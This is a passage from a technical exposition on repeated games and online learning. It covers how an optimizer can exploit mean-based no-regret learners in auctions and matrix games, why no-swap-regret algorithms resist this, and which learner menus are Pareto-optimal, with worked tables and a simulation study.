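| 1/2 | Bids 1 throughout | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Bids 1 throughout | 1 | 1/2 |

A buyer with a value of 1/4 gains 1/4 per round while the item is free and loses 3/4 per round afterwards, so the total gain from bidding 1 returns to zero after another sixth of the game. For a buyer with a value of 1/2, the total reaches zero only in the last round. The seller averages 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/3 per round, a third more than the best fixed price brings.

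To extract the rest, the seller offers many options that become free one after another. Here is a version for 10,000 rounds:

1. Option 1 gives the item away for the first 1,000 rounds and charges 1 for it from then on.
2. Option 2 gives and costs nothing for the first 1,000 rounds. It then gives the item away until round 1,900 and charges 1 afterwards.
3. Each further option becomes free at the moment the one before it starts to charge. Each free period is 10 per cent shorter than the last.

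The table below shows how the buyer behaves when the item is worth 1/2. For simplicity, the totals are calculated as if the item were worth 1/2 in every round.

| Rounds | Buyer's choice | Price | Totals at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Option 1 | 0 | Option 1: 500; option 2: 0 |
| 1,001–1,500 | Option 1 | 1 | Option 1: 250; option 2: 250 |
| 1,501–1,900 | Option 2 | 0 | Option 2: 450; option 3: 0 |
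| 1,901–2,350 | Option 2 | 1 | Option 2: 225; option 3: 225 |
| 2,351–2,710 | Option 3 | 0 | Option 3: 405; option 4: 0 |

The buyer gets the item in all 2,710 of these rounds and pays for it in 950. The same reasoning works for other values. An option that is free for L rounds leads the next option by vL when it starts to charge, where v is the buyer's value. The current option then loses 1 − v per round while the next one gains v, so the lead shrinks by 1 per round. The buyer therefore pays a price of 1 for vL rounds before switching. With 22 options, the free periods add up to about 90 per cent of the game, and the buyer pays about 90 per cent of v on average. For values above 0.9, the seller collects as if the value were 0.9. With shorter free periods and more options, the seller can bring its revenue as close as it likes to the buyer's full average value, which is 1/2 per round in the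 example.

The buyer ends with almost nothing but has no regret, because it would not have done better by sticking to any single option or by never buying. The seller fixes the whole schedule before the first round and needs no information about the distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

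The scheme depends on the buyer being willing to bid more than the item is worth to it, since every option carries a bid of 1. Braverman and colleagues also study buyers who never overbid. Against them, the seller can run an ordinary first-price auction and lower the minimum bid from 1/2 to 1/4 after a third of the game. When its value is 1, the buyer could then pay half as much, but it keeps bidding 1/2 because the total payoff for that bid stays higher than the total for 1/4 until the last round. This auction earns 7/24 per round in the example, still more than 1/4.

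They also describe a buyer's algorithm that defeats all such schemes. At each value, the buyer can choose one of the bids or act as it would if its value were lower. Without the second option, the buyer in the two-bid auction loses money throughout the second half when its value is 1/2, even though by two thirds of the way through it has learned to stop buying when its value is 1/4. When the buyer can copy what it does at lower values, the seller can earn no more in the long run than it would from the best fixed price.

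### The same exploit in a matrix game

A game with three actions for the learner shows the same pattern without random values. The optimizer plays N or Y, the learner plays A, B or C, and the optimizer's payoff comes first:

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays N** | 0, 0 | 1/2, −1/6 | 1, −1/2 |
| **Optimizer plays Y** | 0, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/2 |

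The optimizer earns something only when it plays N and the learner plays B or C, but in just these cases the learner loses. It therefore has to make B and C attractive first. In the first half of the game it plays the mixed strategy N/3 + 2Y/3, against which B and C both earn 1/6 per round and A earns 0. A very slightly higher probability of Y is enough to make the learner choose C. In the second half the optimizer always plays N. In a game of 1,200 rounds, the totals are as follows:

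| After round | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Learner's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 0 |

When the optimizer switches to N, the total for C falls faster than the total for B, so the learner moves to B. It stays there for the rest of the game because B's total remains above A's until the end. The learner averages 0 and has no regret, since no single action would have earned more. But it lost 1/6 in each round it played B, and those rounds make up half the game. Playing A in those rounds instead would have raised its average by 1/12, which is its average swap regret.

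The optimizer averages 1/3 in the first half and 1/2 in the second, or 5/12 overall. By playing the same mixed strategy throughout, it could earn at most 1/3. If it always plays Y with probability q, the learner's best response is A when q is below 1/3, B when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when q is above 2/3. The optimizer gets its maximum of 1/3 either at q = 1/3, where B brings it 2/3 × 1/2, or at q = 2/3, where C brings it 1/3 × 1. Changing its strategy halfway through therefore gains the optimizer 1/12 per round. The learner ends up with 0 instead of the 1/6 it would have had at q = 2/3.

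### Two different first moves

The benchmark of 1/3 is the game's Stackelberg value,

V = max u_O(x, y), taken over all x and all best responses y to x,

where the optimizer gets its preferred action if the learner is indifferent.

The Stackelberg value treats the optimizer as the leader, who repeats one mixed strategy until the learner has adapted to it. The name can be confusing because the learner moves first in the long game, by committing to an algorithm. The Stackelberg value doesn't measure the benefit the learner gets from that commitment.

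Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to V against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can play. If the action b the optimizer wants to induce is not weakly dominated, there is a mixed strategy x′ against which b beats every other action by some margin κ. The optimizer then plays its Stackelberg strategy with probability 1 − δ and x′ with probability δ. Whenever the learner plays something other than b, it earns at least δκ less than b would have earned, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. Mixing in x′ lowers the optimizer's payoff by an amount proportional to δ, which the optimizer can make as small as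 it likes.

Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can therefore average at least V per round. The learner is non-manipulable if the optimizer can't average more than that. Deng and colleagues show that every no-regret learner is non-manipulable in games where the two payoffs always add up to the same constant. The same is true whenever the learner has only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret. With three actions, a no-regret learner can be manipulated. In one of their games, with payoffs between −2 and 2, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimizer averages 1 per round against a mean-based learner by playing one action for half the game and the other for the rest.

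### The menu that removes the exploit

A CSP φ has no swap regret if, for every action j of the learner and every possible substitute k,

Σᵢ φᵢⱼ [u_L(i, j) − u_L(i, k)] ≥ 0.

The set of all CSPs that satisfy these inequalities is the no-swap-regret menu, written M_NSR. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that it has a simple description:

*M_NSR is the convex hull of all x ⊗ y in which y is a best response to x.*

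If the optimizer always plays x and the learner always plays a best response y to x, no substitution can help the learner, so x ⊗ y belongs to M_NSR. The inequalities that define M_NSR are linear, so every weighted average of such points also belongs to M_NSR, which proves one direction.

For the other direction, take any φ in M_NSR and sort the rounds by the learner's action. Let wⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ be the share of rounds in which the learner plays j, and let xʲ be the optimizer's average strategy in those rounds, with entries φᵢⱼ/wⱼ. Then

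φ = Σⱼ wⱼ (xʲ ⊗ j),

where actions that the learner never plays drop out. Dividing the inequality for j and k by wⱼ gives u_L(xʲ, j) ≥ u_L(xʲ, k). Since this holds for every k, j is a best response to xʲ, and φ is a weighted average of points of the required form.

The proof also shows why the menu cannot be manipulated. The optimizer's payoff is linear, so one of the menu's corners is a best choice for it. Each corner has the form x ⊗ y, where y is a best response to x, and by definition no such point gives the optimizer more than V. The menu also contains a point that gives it exactly V. So whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, the most it can get against this menu is V, and it can get that by playing one fixed mixed strategy.

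In the game with A, B and C, the menu has six corners:

| Optimizer's strategy | Learner's action | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2N/3 + Y/3 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2N/3 + Y/3 | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| N/3 + 2Y/3 | B | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| N/3 + 2Y/3 | C | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Y | C | 0 | 1/2 |

The exploit results in half (N/3 + 2Y/3) ⊗ C and half N ⊗ B. This lies outside the menu because the optimizer plays only N when the learner plays B, and the best response to N is A. Hartline explains how a no-swap-regret learner avoids the trap in the corresponding game of Deng and colleagues. The learner records payoffs separately for each action it plays, so when it switches to a new action, it starts collecting fresh data instead of relying on old averages. Here, its record for B would soon consist almost entirely of rounds in which A would have been better, and the learner would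 stop playing B after a vanishing share of the game.

### One menu for all no-swap-regret algorithms

The known no-swap-regret algorithms work in quite different ways, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that they all have the same menu, M_NSR, if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

Such an algorithm cannot allow any outcome outside M_NSR, because its average swap regret goes to zero. The optimizer can also reach all of M_NSR. Suppose first that y is the only best response to x. If the optimizer plays x in every round, the learner must play y in almost all of them, so x ⊗ y is on the menu. If several actions are best responses to x, the optimizer can make any one of them, y, the only best response by mixing a little of another strategy into x, as it did to secure the Stackelberg value. As the amount added goes to zero, the outcomes approach x ⊗ y, which is on the menu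 because menus are closed. The menu therefore contains every corner of M_NSR and, because it is convex, the rest of M_NSR too.

This second argument uses only ordinary regret, so every no-regret menu contains M_NSR. A no-regret algorithm that isn't no-swap-regret therefore offers the optimizer every outcome in M_NSR, and possibly others.

If one of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, two no-swap-regret algorithms can have different menus. Suppose the learner's action P always pays it 1, while Q pays it 1 against the optimizer's action U and 0 against D. A learner that always plays P has no swap regret. Another learner plays Q until the optimizer's probabilities of playing D add up to more than 1, then plays P for the rest of the game. Its total swap regret is at most 2, so its average per round goes to zero. But the second menu contains (U, Q) and the first doesn't, so an optimizer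 who earns 1 at (U, Q) and 0 everywhere else can average 1 per round against the second learner and only 0 against the first. Raising or lowering Q's payoff against U by any amount removes this exception. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that a small random change to the learner's payoffs removes all weakly dominated actions with probability 1.

### Is no swap regret necessary?

Deng and colleagues showed that a no-swap-regret algorithm is enough to keep the optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value, even if some actions are weakly dominated. Three years later, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022): if an algorithm has a total swap regret of R against some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than V × T against it.

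They construct the optimizer's payoffs from the learner's mistakes. Let π be the substitution that would have helped the learner most, and set

u_O(i, j) = ½ [u_L(i, π(j)) − u_L(i, j)].

The optimizer then earns half of what the learner loses by not making the substitution, for a total of R/2 over the whole sequence. If the learner best-responds to a fixed strategy, no substitution can improve its payoff, so the optimizer earns nothing and the Stackelberg value is at most 0.

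In the game with A, B and C, the best substitution replaces B with A. The formula gives the optimizer a payoff of 1/12 at (N, B), −1/6 at (Y, B) and 0 elsewhere. With these payoffs, an optimizer that follows the earlier plan gets 1/12 in half of the rounds, so it averages 1/24 per round. This is half the learner's average swap regret and exceeds the optimizer's Stackelberg value, which is 0.

The general result allows payoffs between −1 and 1 and needs a game large enough to produce any sequence of such payoffs. Mansour and colleagues give the optimizer one action for every possible list of payoffs of −1 or 1 to the learner's N actions, so the optimizer has 2^N actions, or 1,024 when the learner has ten. If an algorithm is not no-swap-regret, there is a single such game in which the optimizer beats V by a fixed amount per round for infinitely many game lengths T. The equivalence applies to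 games whose payoffs depend only on the two players' actions. A learner with private information, like the buyer in the auction, needs a stronger condition.

The converse guarantees only that some opponent can profit from the learner's swap regret. That opponent's payoffs are chosen for this purpose, and a learner may never face one like it. The learner also doesn't necessarily do worse when the optimizer gets more than V. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best response is always to defect, so the Stackelberg value is 1. If the learner plays tit-for-tat instead, the optimizer can get 3, and the learner then gets 3 as well. The optimizer can do this with a fixed strategy, so V is no longer the right benchmark for fixed strategies once the learner's algorithm allows regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also mention contracts in which both sides do better if the learner can be manipulated.

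### How long the protection takes

In a game of realistic length, even a no-swap-regret learner still has some swap regret. Hartline shows that if the average swap regret is r, the optimizer's average payoff is at most V + C × r, where C is a constant that depends on the game. This constant can be very large, as a version of his example shows:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
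| **Optimizer plays Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Optimizer plays Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best response to Up is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if the learner plays Left against Up, it loses only 0.01 while the optimizer gains 1, so C is 100. Suppose the learner runs multiplicative weights with a learning rate suited to payoffs of up to 1 and a game of 10,000 rounds. With two actions, this is a no-swap-regret algorithm. If the optimizer always plays Up, the learner still plays Left in about 40 per cent of the rounds, and the optimizer averages 0.4 instead of 0. The usual regret bound guarantees that the optimizer averages less than 0.1 only if the game lasts more than about 2.8 million rounds.

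The delay reduces the learner's payoff by only about 0.004 per round. It is a serious problem only for someone who cares about the optimizer's gain, such as a regulator. A learner that knew its payoffs never exceed 0.01 could raise its learning rate and abandon Left within a few hundred rounds, but not if the same game contained other actions with payoffs close to 1.

Protection against swap regret is also slower to obtain in general. For N actions and T rounds, Mansour and colleagues give the standard bounds as a constant times √(T log N) for total regret and √(TN log N) for total swap regret, the second of which comes from Blum and Mansour's construction. A learner therefore needs about N times as many rounds to get the same guarantee on average swap regret as on average regret. Each round also takes more computation, because the learner runs N copies of a no-regret algorithm and has to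 find the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Braverman and colleagues avoid this step in their algorithm for a single buyer, in which the buyer only needs to consider acting as if its value were lower.

### How hard it is to plan an exploit

Mean-based algorithms can be hard to exploit, which gives a learner some reason to use one despite these risks. Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's task as a control problem, in which the state is the list of the learner's N totals and the optimizer's moves change that state. In the game with A, B and C, the optimizer first moves the state along the boundary where B and C are tied, and then across the region where B leads until it reaches the boundary with A. Only the differences between totals matter, and any consecutive steps within one region can be merged into one. Despite these simplifications, Deng and colleagues could not say how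 to find the best path in general, even with unlimited computation. They conjectured that a path of at most N steps, or a cycle of at most N steps repeated on the same or a growing scale, is always enough.

An optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs must also discover by experiment how the learner responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions in which an optimizer can find its Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds polynomial in M against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against mean-based learners. Long memory can thus make a learner's responses harder to discover, even though it can also make the learner easier to mislead. To test a new strategy against a mean-based learner, the optimizer may first have to play it long enough to outweigh all its earlier play.

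Better information helps the optimizer. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) give the optimizer a simulator that predicts the learner's next move. If the simulator is accurate enough, the optimizer can find a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy in a polynomial number of interactions, for a large class of games and learners. This result assumes that the Stackelberg strategy is unique and that each action the learner might use is a best response to a reasonably large share of the optimizer's strategies. If the optimizer instead has a possibly wrong prediction of the learner's payoffs, it generally cannot guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. These results concern reaching the Stackelberg value, and to exceed it the optimizer also needs a plan.

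Still, a learner should not rely on its opponent's ignorance. The seller in the auction only has to follow a price schedule published in 2017. It does not solve a control problem, and it knows neither the buyer's values nor which mean-based algorithm the buyer is running.

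## When one menu is better than another for every opponent

A non-manipulable menu caps the optimizer's payoff. The learner cares about its own payoff, which depends on the optimizer it happens to meet. Write V_L(M, u_O) for what the learner gets when an optimizer with payoff function u_O picks its favourite point of the menu M, with ties going the learner's way. A learner who knows its own payoffs but not u_O has good reason to replace M with M′ if

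V_L(M′, u_O) ≥ V_L(M, u_O) for every u_O, and V_L(M′, u_O) > V_L(M, u_O) for at least one.

In this case M′ Pareto-dominates M, in the terminology of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. A menu is Pareto-optimal if no valid menu dominates it. (Their February 2024 preprint prints the inequalities the other way round in its definition for menus, but its definition for algorithms and its proofs use the direction given here.)

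The comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely each u_O is, and a dominating menu also does at least as well on average against any mixture of opponents. If M′ is strictly better against one u_O, it is strictly better against a region of payoff functions, so a u_O drawn at random has a positive chance of being in that region.

### An outcome that never hurts

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner gets its highest payoff, 5, from the action pair (C, D). Tit-for-tat's menu lacks this pair, because under tit-for-tat (C, D) and (D, C) occur equally often in the long run.

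Adding (C, D) to that menu and taking the convex hull gives a new menu, which is valid because it contains a valid one. Each optimizer either keeps its old choice or moves to (C, D), the learner's best outcome, so the learner never does worse. Against an optimizer with the same payoffs as its own, the learner does better, because that optimizer would have picked (C, C) from the old menu, which gives the learner 3, and picks (C, D) from the new one, which gives it 5. Tit-for-tat is therefore Pareto-dominated. The same argument works in any game, so every Pareto-optimal menu contains the learner's best outcome.

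This improvement has little practical value, since few opponents want to cooperate with a constant defector. The ordinary optimizer gets 0 at (C, D), so it keeps cooperating for a payoff of 3. But Pareto-dominance is defined over every possible payoff function, including strange ones.

### Why a larger menu can be better or worse

Any other addition is risky because it may draw some optimizers away from outcomes that are good for the learner, even if it draws others away from bad ones. The table shows the learner's payoff from three menus in the prisoner's dilemma. Each menu contains the one to its left, and "extended tit-for-tat" is the menu just constructed.

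| Optimizer's payoffs at (C, C), (C, D), (D, C), (D, D) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Extended tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.5, 2.5, 5, 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 6.01, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 5, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

None of the three menus dominates another. The first row shows the ordinary optimizer. Grim trigger adds (C, C) to the menu of "always defect", and this optimizer switches to it from (D, D), which triples the learner's payoff. The optimizer in the second row adds half of the learner's payoff to its own. It cooperates even with a constant defector, which gives the learner 5, but it prefers (C, C) when grim trigger makes that available, and the learner then gets 3. Alternation, which only the third menu contains, lowers the learner's payoff in the third row and raises it in the fourth.

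### The picture with two curves

The general reason for this is visible in a plot with the learner's payoff on the horizontal axis and the ordinary optimizer's on the vertical axis. Each menu becomes a convex shape with a concave upper edge. For "always defect", the edge is a straight line from (1, 1) to (5, 0), with slope −1/4. For grim trigger, it rises from (1, 1) to (3, 3) with slope 1, then falls to (5, 0) with slope −3/2.

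An optimizer that maximizes its ordinary payoff plus c times the learner's picks the point where the slope of the edge passes −c. With c = 0, it picks (1, 1) from the first edge and (3, 3) from the second, so the learner prefers grim trigger. With c = 1/2, it picks (5, 0) from the first edge and still picks (3, 3) from the second, so the learner prefers "always defect".

In general, let f and g be two different concave curves over the same interval that meet at the right end, with f no higher than g at the left end. Over the whole interval, f rises at least as much as g, so f is steeper than g somewhere, in the sense of having the greater signed slope. An optimizer whose −c lies between the two slopes there picks a point farther to the right on f than on g. The learner gets more at that point, so g's menu does not dominate f's.

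Arunachaleswaran and colleagues derive two rules from this, both for menus that contain the learner's best outcome:

1. A menu cannot dominate another menu if it contains an outcome that the other lacks.
2. Two different menus with the same worst points for the learner cannot dominate each other.

For the first rule, they choose the vertical axis so that the extra outcome sticks out above the other menu, and compare the curves only to the right of that outcome. The second rule follows directly because the curves then meet at both ends.

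The rules decide the cases in the table. Suppose some menu dominated grim trigger's. We can assume it contains (C, D), because adding that point only improves it. By the first rule, it must lie inside grim trigger's triangle. An optimizer who always defects limits any learner to a payoff of at most 1, so every valid menu contains a point worth 1 or less to the learner. The only such point in the triangle is (D, D). Both menus therefore have the same worst point, and by the second rule the other menu cannot dominate grim trigger's. So grim trigger is Pareto-optimal, even though a learner who ends up at (C, C) has an average regret of 2. The same argument works for extended tit-for-tat.

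### The test for no-regret menus

For menus without regret, the worst points alone decide the matter. The learner's security value is the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the optimizer does:

s = min over x of max over y of u_L(x, y).

No menu can keep the learner above s in every outcome, because the optimizer can play the x that attains the minimum. A no-regret learner also never falls below s, since its best single action would have earned at least that. All no-regret menus therefore have the same worst payoff, s, but they can differ in how many outcomes give it. The main theorem of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is as follows:

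*A no-regret menu with finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal if and only if its worst points for the learner are exactly the worst points of the no-swap-regret menu M_NSR.*

Like the two rules, it assumes that the learner has a unique best outcome and no weakly dominated actions.

Suppose first that M passes the test and that some M′ dominates it. As before, we can add the learner's best outcome to M′. By the first rule, M′ lies inside M, so it is also a no-regret menu and contains M_NSR. The worst points of M′ therefore include those of M_NSR. They are also all worst points of M, because M′ lies inside M and has the same worst payoff. Since M_NSR and M have the same worst points, M′ has them too, so by the second rule M′ cannot dominate M.

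If M fails the test, it has a corner φ₀ that is worth only s to the learner and lies outside M_NSR. The convex hull of M_NSR and M's other corners is a smaller menu, and it is valid because it contains M_NSR. An optimizer who used to pick φ₀ must now pick another point, which is no worse for the learner than the worst point of M. Other optimizers keep their choices. By the first rule, the smaller menu is strictly better against some optimizer, so it dominates M. Removing every such corner this way gives a menu that passes the test.

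M_NSR passes trivially, so every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal.

Only the deletion step of the proof needs the menu to have finitely many corners. If a menu has a rounded edge, a corner may be the limit of other corners. Removing that corner has no effect, because a menu must be closed and closing the set puts the corner back. For example, closing a disc with one rim point removed gives the full disc. The other half of the proof doesn't depend on the number of corners, so any no-regret menu with the right worst points is Pareto-optimal.

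Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conjecture that the full equivalence also holds for rounded menus. They still list this as open in their July 2024 paper for the EC conference, and the summary of Arunachaleswaran's 2025 thesis, *Learning, Games and Optimality*, mentions no solution. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows that having no regret is not enough. The learner gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and its security value is 0. Suppose both players always match, with a third of the rounds each on rock, paper and scissors. The learner averages 0, and any single action would also have averaged 0 because the optimizer plays all three equally often, so the learner has no regret. But if it had played paper wherever it played rock, scissors wherever it played paper, and rock wherever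 it played scissors, it would have won every round, so its swap regret is 1.

Let M_NR be the full no-regret menu, the set of all CSPs without regret. It is valid because it contains M_NSR, and it has finitely many corners because finitely many linear inequalities define it. The matching outcome is one of its worst points but lies outside M_NSR, so M_NR fails the test. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this game, because the learner's three ways of winning tie for best outcome. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that the argument still holds under small changes to the payoffs, which break the tie.

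The learner does worse with M_NR against an optimizer that earns 1 when the players' moves match and 0 otherwise. From M_NR, the optimizer picks the matching outcome and gets 1, while the learner gets 0. A no-swap-regret learner would not keep matching, so the optimizer does best against it by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time, to which paper is a best response. The players then match in two thirds of the rounds and the learner wins the rest, so the learner averages 1/3.

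### Multiplicative weights

Few people would deliberately run an algorithm whose menu is all of M_NR. Many do run multiplicative weights, which belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). In round t, an FTRL algorithm plays the mixed strategy y that maximizes

u_L(x₁, y) + … + u_L(xₜ₋₁, y) − R(y)/η.

The first terms are what y would have earned so far. R is a strongly convex penalty that keeps the learner from switching entirely to the current leader, and η is the learning rate. The result is multiplicative weights if R(y) is the sum of yⱼ log yⱼ over all actions, and online gradient descent if R(y) is half the squared length of y.

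Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in some games another menu dominates the menu of every FTRL algorithm. Their example uses the learner's payoffs from the previous section's game with actions A, B and C, and the result still holds if these payoffs change slightly. No game with fewer actions would work because, as they point out in their talk, the optimizer needs at least two actions to vary its play, and the learner needs at least three for regret and swap regret to differ.

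The security value of this game is 0. The exploit from the previous section leaves the learner with exactly 0 and a swap regret of 1/12, so its outcome is a worst point outside M_NSR. Such points are easy to find for mean-based learners. A learner that always best-responds to the optimizer's average past play ends up with exactly what its best single action would have earned against the optimizer's overall average. The optimizer can therefore switch strategies freely, and the learner still gets exactly the security value as long as that overall average is the strategy that holds the learner to it, here 2N/3 + Y/3.

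What remains is to show that the menu has finitely many corners, and this takes up most of the proof. Describe the optimizer's plan as a list of segments. In each segment the optimizer plays one mixed strategy, and the learner plays one action that is a best response to the optimizer's average play both at the start and at the end of the segment. The argument then has three steps:

1. In a game with two optimizer actions and three learner actions, every plan is a mixture of plans or repeating cycles with at most three segments. This agrees with the conjecture of Deng and colleagues.
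2. Only finitely many sequences of learner actions have length three or less. For each of them, finitely many linear inequalities describe the CSPs that the optimizer can bring about, so the set of all these CSPs and their mixtures has finitely many corners.
3. FTRL algorithms could still behave differently from one another when several actions are nearly tied. In this game at most two actions can be close to the lead at once, and with two contenders the known upper and lower bounds on FTRL's regret leave too little room for a difference in the long run.

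All FTRL algorithms therefore have the same menu in this game, and that menu fails the test. In other games, dominance depends on the open conjecture if the optimizer can push multiplicative weights to a worst point outside M_NSR but nobody knows whether the menu has finitely many corners.

### Why no-swap-regret is not the only answer

In many cases, according to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the menu that dominates FTRL's is a Pareto-optimal menu other than M_NSR. So a learner that replaces multiplicative weights with a no-swap-regret algorithm isn't guaranteed to do at least as well against every opponent.

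The A, B, C game provides an example. Call the optimizer from the previous section the first optimizer, and let a second one have these payoffs:

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays N** | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Optimizer plays Y** | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The second optimizer's best plan against multiplicative weights starts with 2N/3 + Y/3, with very slightly more N so that the learner plays A. In a game of 1,200 rounds, the totals after round 600 are about 0 for A, 0 for B and −100 for C. The optimizer then switches to Y. C's total rises by 1/2 per round and B's by only 1/3, but C starts 100 behind and catches up only in the last round. The learner therefore plays B throughout the second half and earns 200 in all, or 1/6 per round, while the optimizer averages 1.5. Let Q be the resulting CSP.

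Playing C in the second half would have earned the learner more, so Q has positive swap regret and lies outside M_NSR. A no-swap-regret learner would soon move from B to C, where this optimizer gets only 0.1. The optimizer therefore keeps the learner at A, where the optimizer gets 1 per round and the learner gets 0, so both players would do better if the learner could be manipulated.

The deletion procedure removes only corners where the learner gets its security value of 0. The learner gets 1/6 at Q, a corner of FTRL's menu, so Q remains in the dominating menu.

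For a learner who wants to add outcomes to M_NSR with a particular opponent in mind, the theorem also shows which additions keep the menu Pareto-optimal: any finite number of outcomes that leave the learner without regret and give it strictly more than its security value. The worst points then stay the same. Q qualifies, since its regret is 0 and its value is 1/6. The learner's payoffs from four menus are:

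| Learner's menu | Against the first optimizer | Against the second optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0 | 1/6 |
| No-swap-regret (M_NSR) | 1/6 | 0 |
| M_NSR with Q added | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Always C | −1/2 | 1/2 |

(The value of 1/6 for M_NSR against the first optimizer relies on the tie-break in the learner's favour, because that optimizer likes another outcome equally well.)

M_NSR is Pareto-optimal, so adding Q must leave the learner worse off against some optimizer, even though it looks like a pure gain in this table. For example, if the second optimizer's payoff at (Y, C) is raised from 0.1 to 1.2, that optimizer picks (Y, C) from M_NSR, which is worth 1/2 to the learner. Once Q is added, the optimizer picks Q instead, for a payoff of 1.5, and the learner's payoff drops to 1/6.

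The last row of the table shows that a Pareto-optimal menu can still do badly against some optimizers. "Always C" is Pareto-optimal because C is the learner's part of its best outcome, (Y, C). The menu contains that outcome and exactly one point x ⊗ C for each strategy x of the optimizer. Nothing can be removed without making the menu invalid, so by the first rule no other menu dominates it. Yet the first optimizer plays N, and the learner gets −1/2 in every round, below its security value of 0. The menu is still undominated because always playing C does better against an optimizer who would otherwise have steered the learner to A.

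There are thus infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus, and no one has fully described those that allow regret. M_NSR stands out among them because every no-regret menu contains it. A learner who insists on no regret and has no guess about its opponent has no particular reason to add anything to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner has only two actions, so M_NR and M_NSR coincide, and the learner can improve on mutual defection only by accepting regret.

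### Two learners playing each other

Simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) seem to contradict the case for no-swap-regret. They paired three kinds of player: one that plays at random, one that runs multiplicative weights, and one that runs Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret construction on top of multiplicative weights. The games included first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, pricing games, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different meeting points. In the auctions, the item was worth 1 to each bidder, and bids came in steps of 0.05. Each pairing played 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

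Xu and colleagues report that moving from no-regret to no-swap-regret usually lowered a player's own payoff and raised its opponent's. They traced this to speed, since in a game with K actions Blum and Mansour's construction at first learns about K times more slowly. They then repeated the comparison with a higher learning rate for the no-swap-regret player. These are the first player's average payoffs per round:

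| Game and opponent | Multiplicative weights | No-swap-regret | Multiplicative weights, rates adjusted | No-swap-regret, rates adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, multiplicative weights | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| First-price auction, no-swap-regret | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Second-price auction, multiplicative weights | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Second-price auction, no-swap-regret | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
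| Prisoner's dilemma, either | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Battle of the sexes, multiplicative weights | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Battle of the sexes, no-swap-regret | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

At equal rates, the no-swap-regret player did worse in the second-price auction and the battle of the sexes, equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and better in the first-price auction, so "usually" slightly overstates the result for these four games. After the adjustment, most of the losses disappeared or turned into gains. But the adjustment is crude, and with 20 possible bids it seems to have made the no-swap-regret bidder the faster learner.

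The battle of the sexes shows most clearly that these differences do not come from menus. Each player has two actions, so with learning rates that make regret vanish, both algorithms are no-swap-regret and have the same menu. But the player who learns faster settles on its preferred meeting point first, and the slower player then adapts to it.

Pareto-dominance concerns an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and steers play to its own favourite point of the menu. Another learning algorithm doesn't steer this way. In the long run, the two algorithms end up at some point on both their menus, which depends on their speeds and starting positions. Regret guarantees alone don't determine that point. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* defines a kind of equilibrium in which each player satisfies its own regret constraint, and shows that for each such equilibrium, some pair of algorithms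 reaches it while keeping their guarantees against all other opponents. If both players have no swap regret, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, a result restated in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025). These are the CSPs in which neither player could gain by replacing one of its actions with another, and a game may have many of them with very different payoffs.

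To look for effects other than speed, Xu and colleagues also generated games with random payoffs between 0 and 1 and had both algorithms play against multiplicative weights. In games with two to five actions per player, they found no difference above 0.1. With seven actions, they found a few games in which the no-swap-regret player earned about 0.1 more per round and others in which it earned about 0.1 less. They could not tell whether the algorithms had reached different equilibria in these games or were still learning at different speeds.

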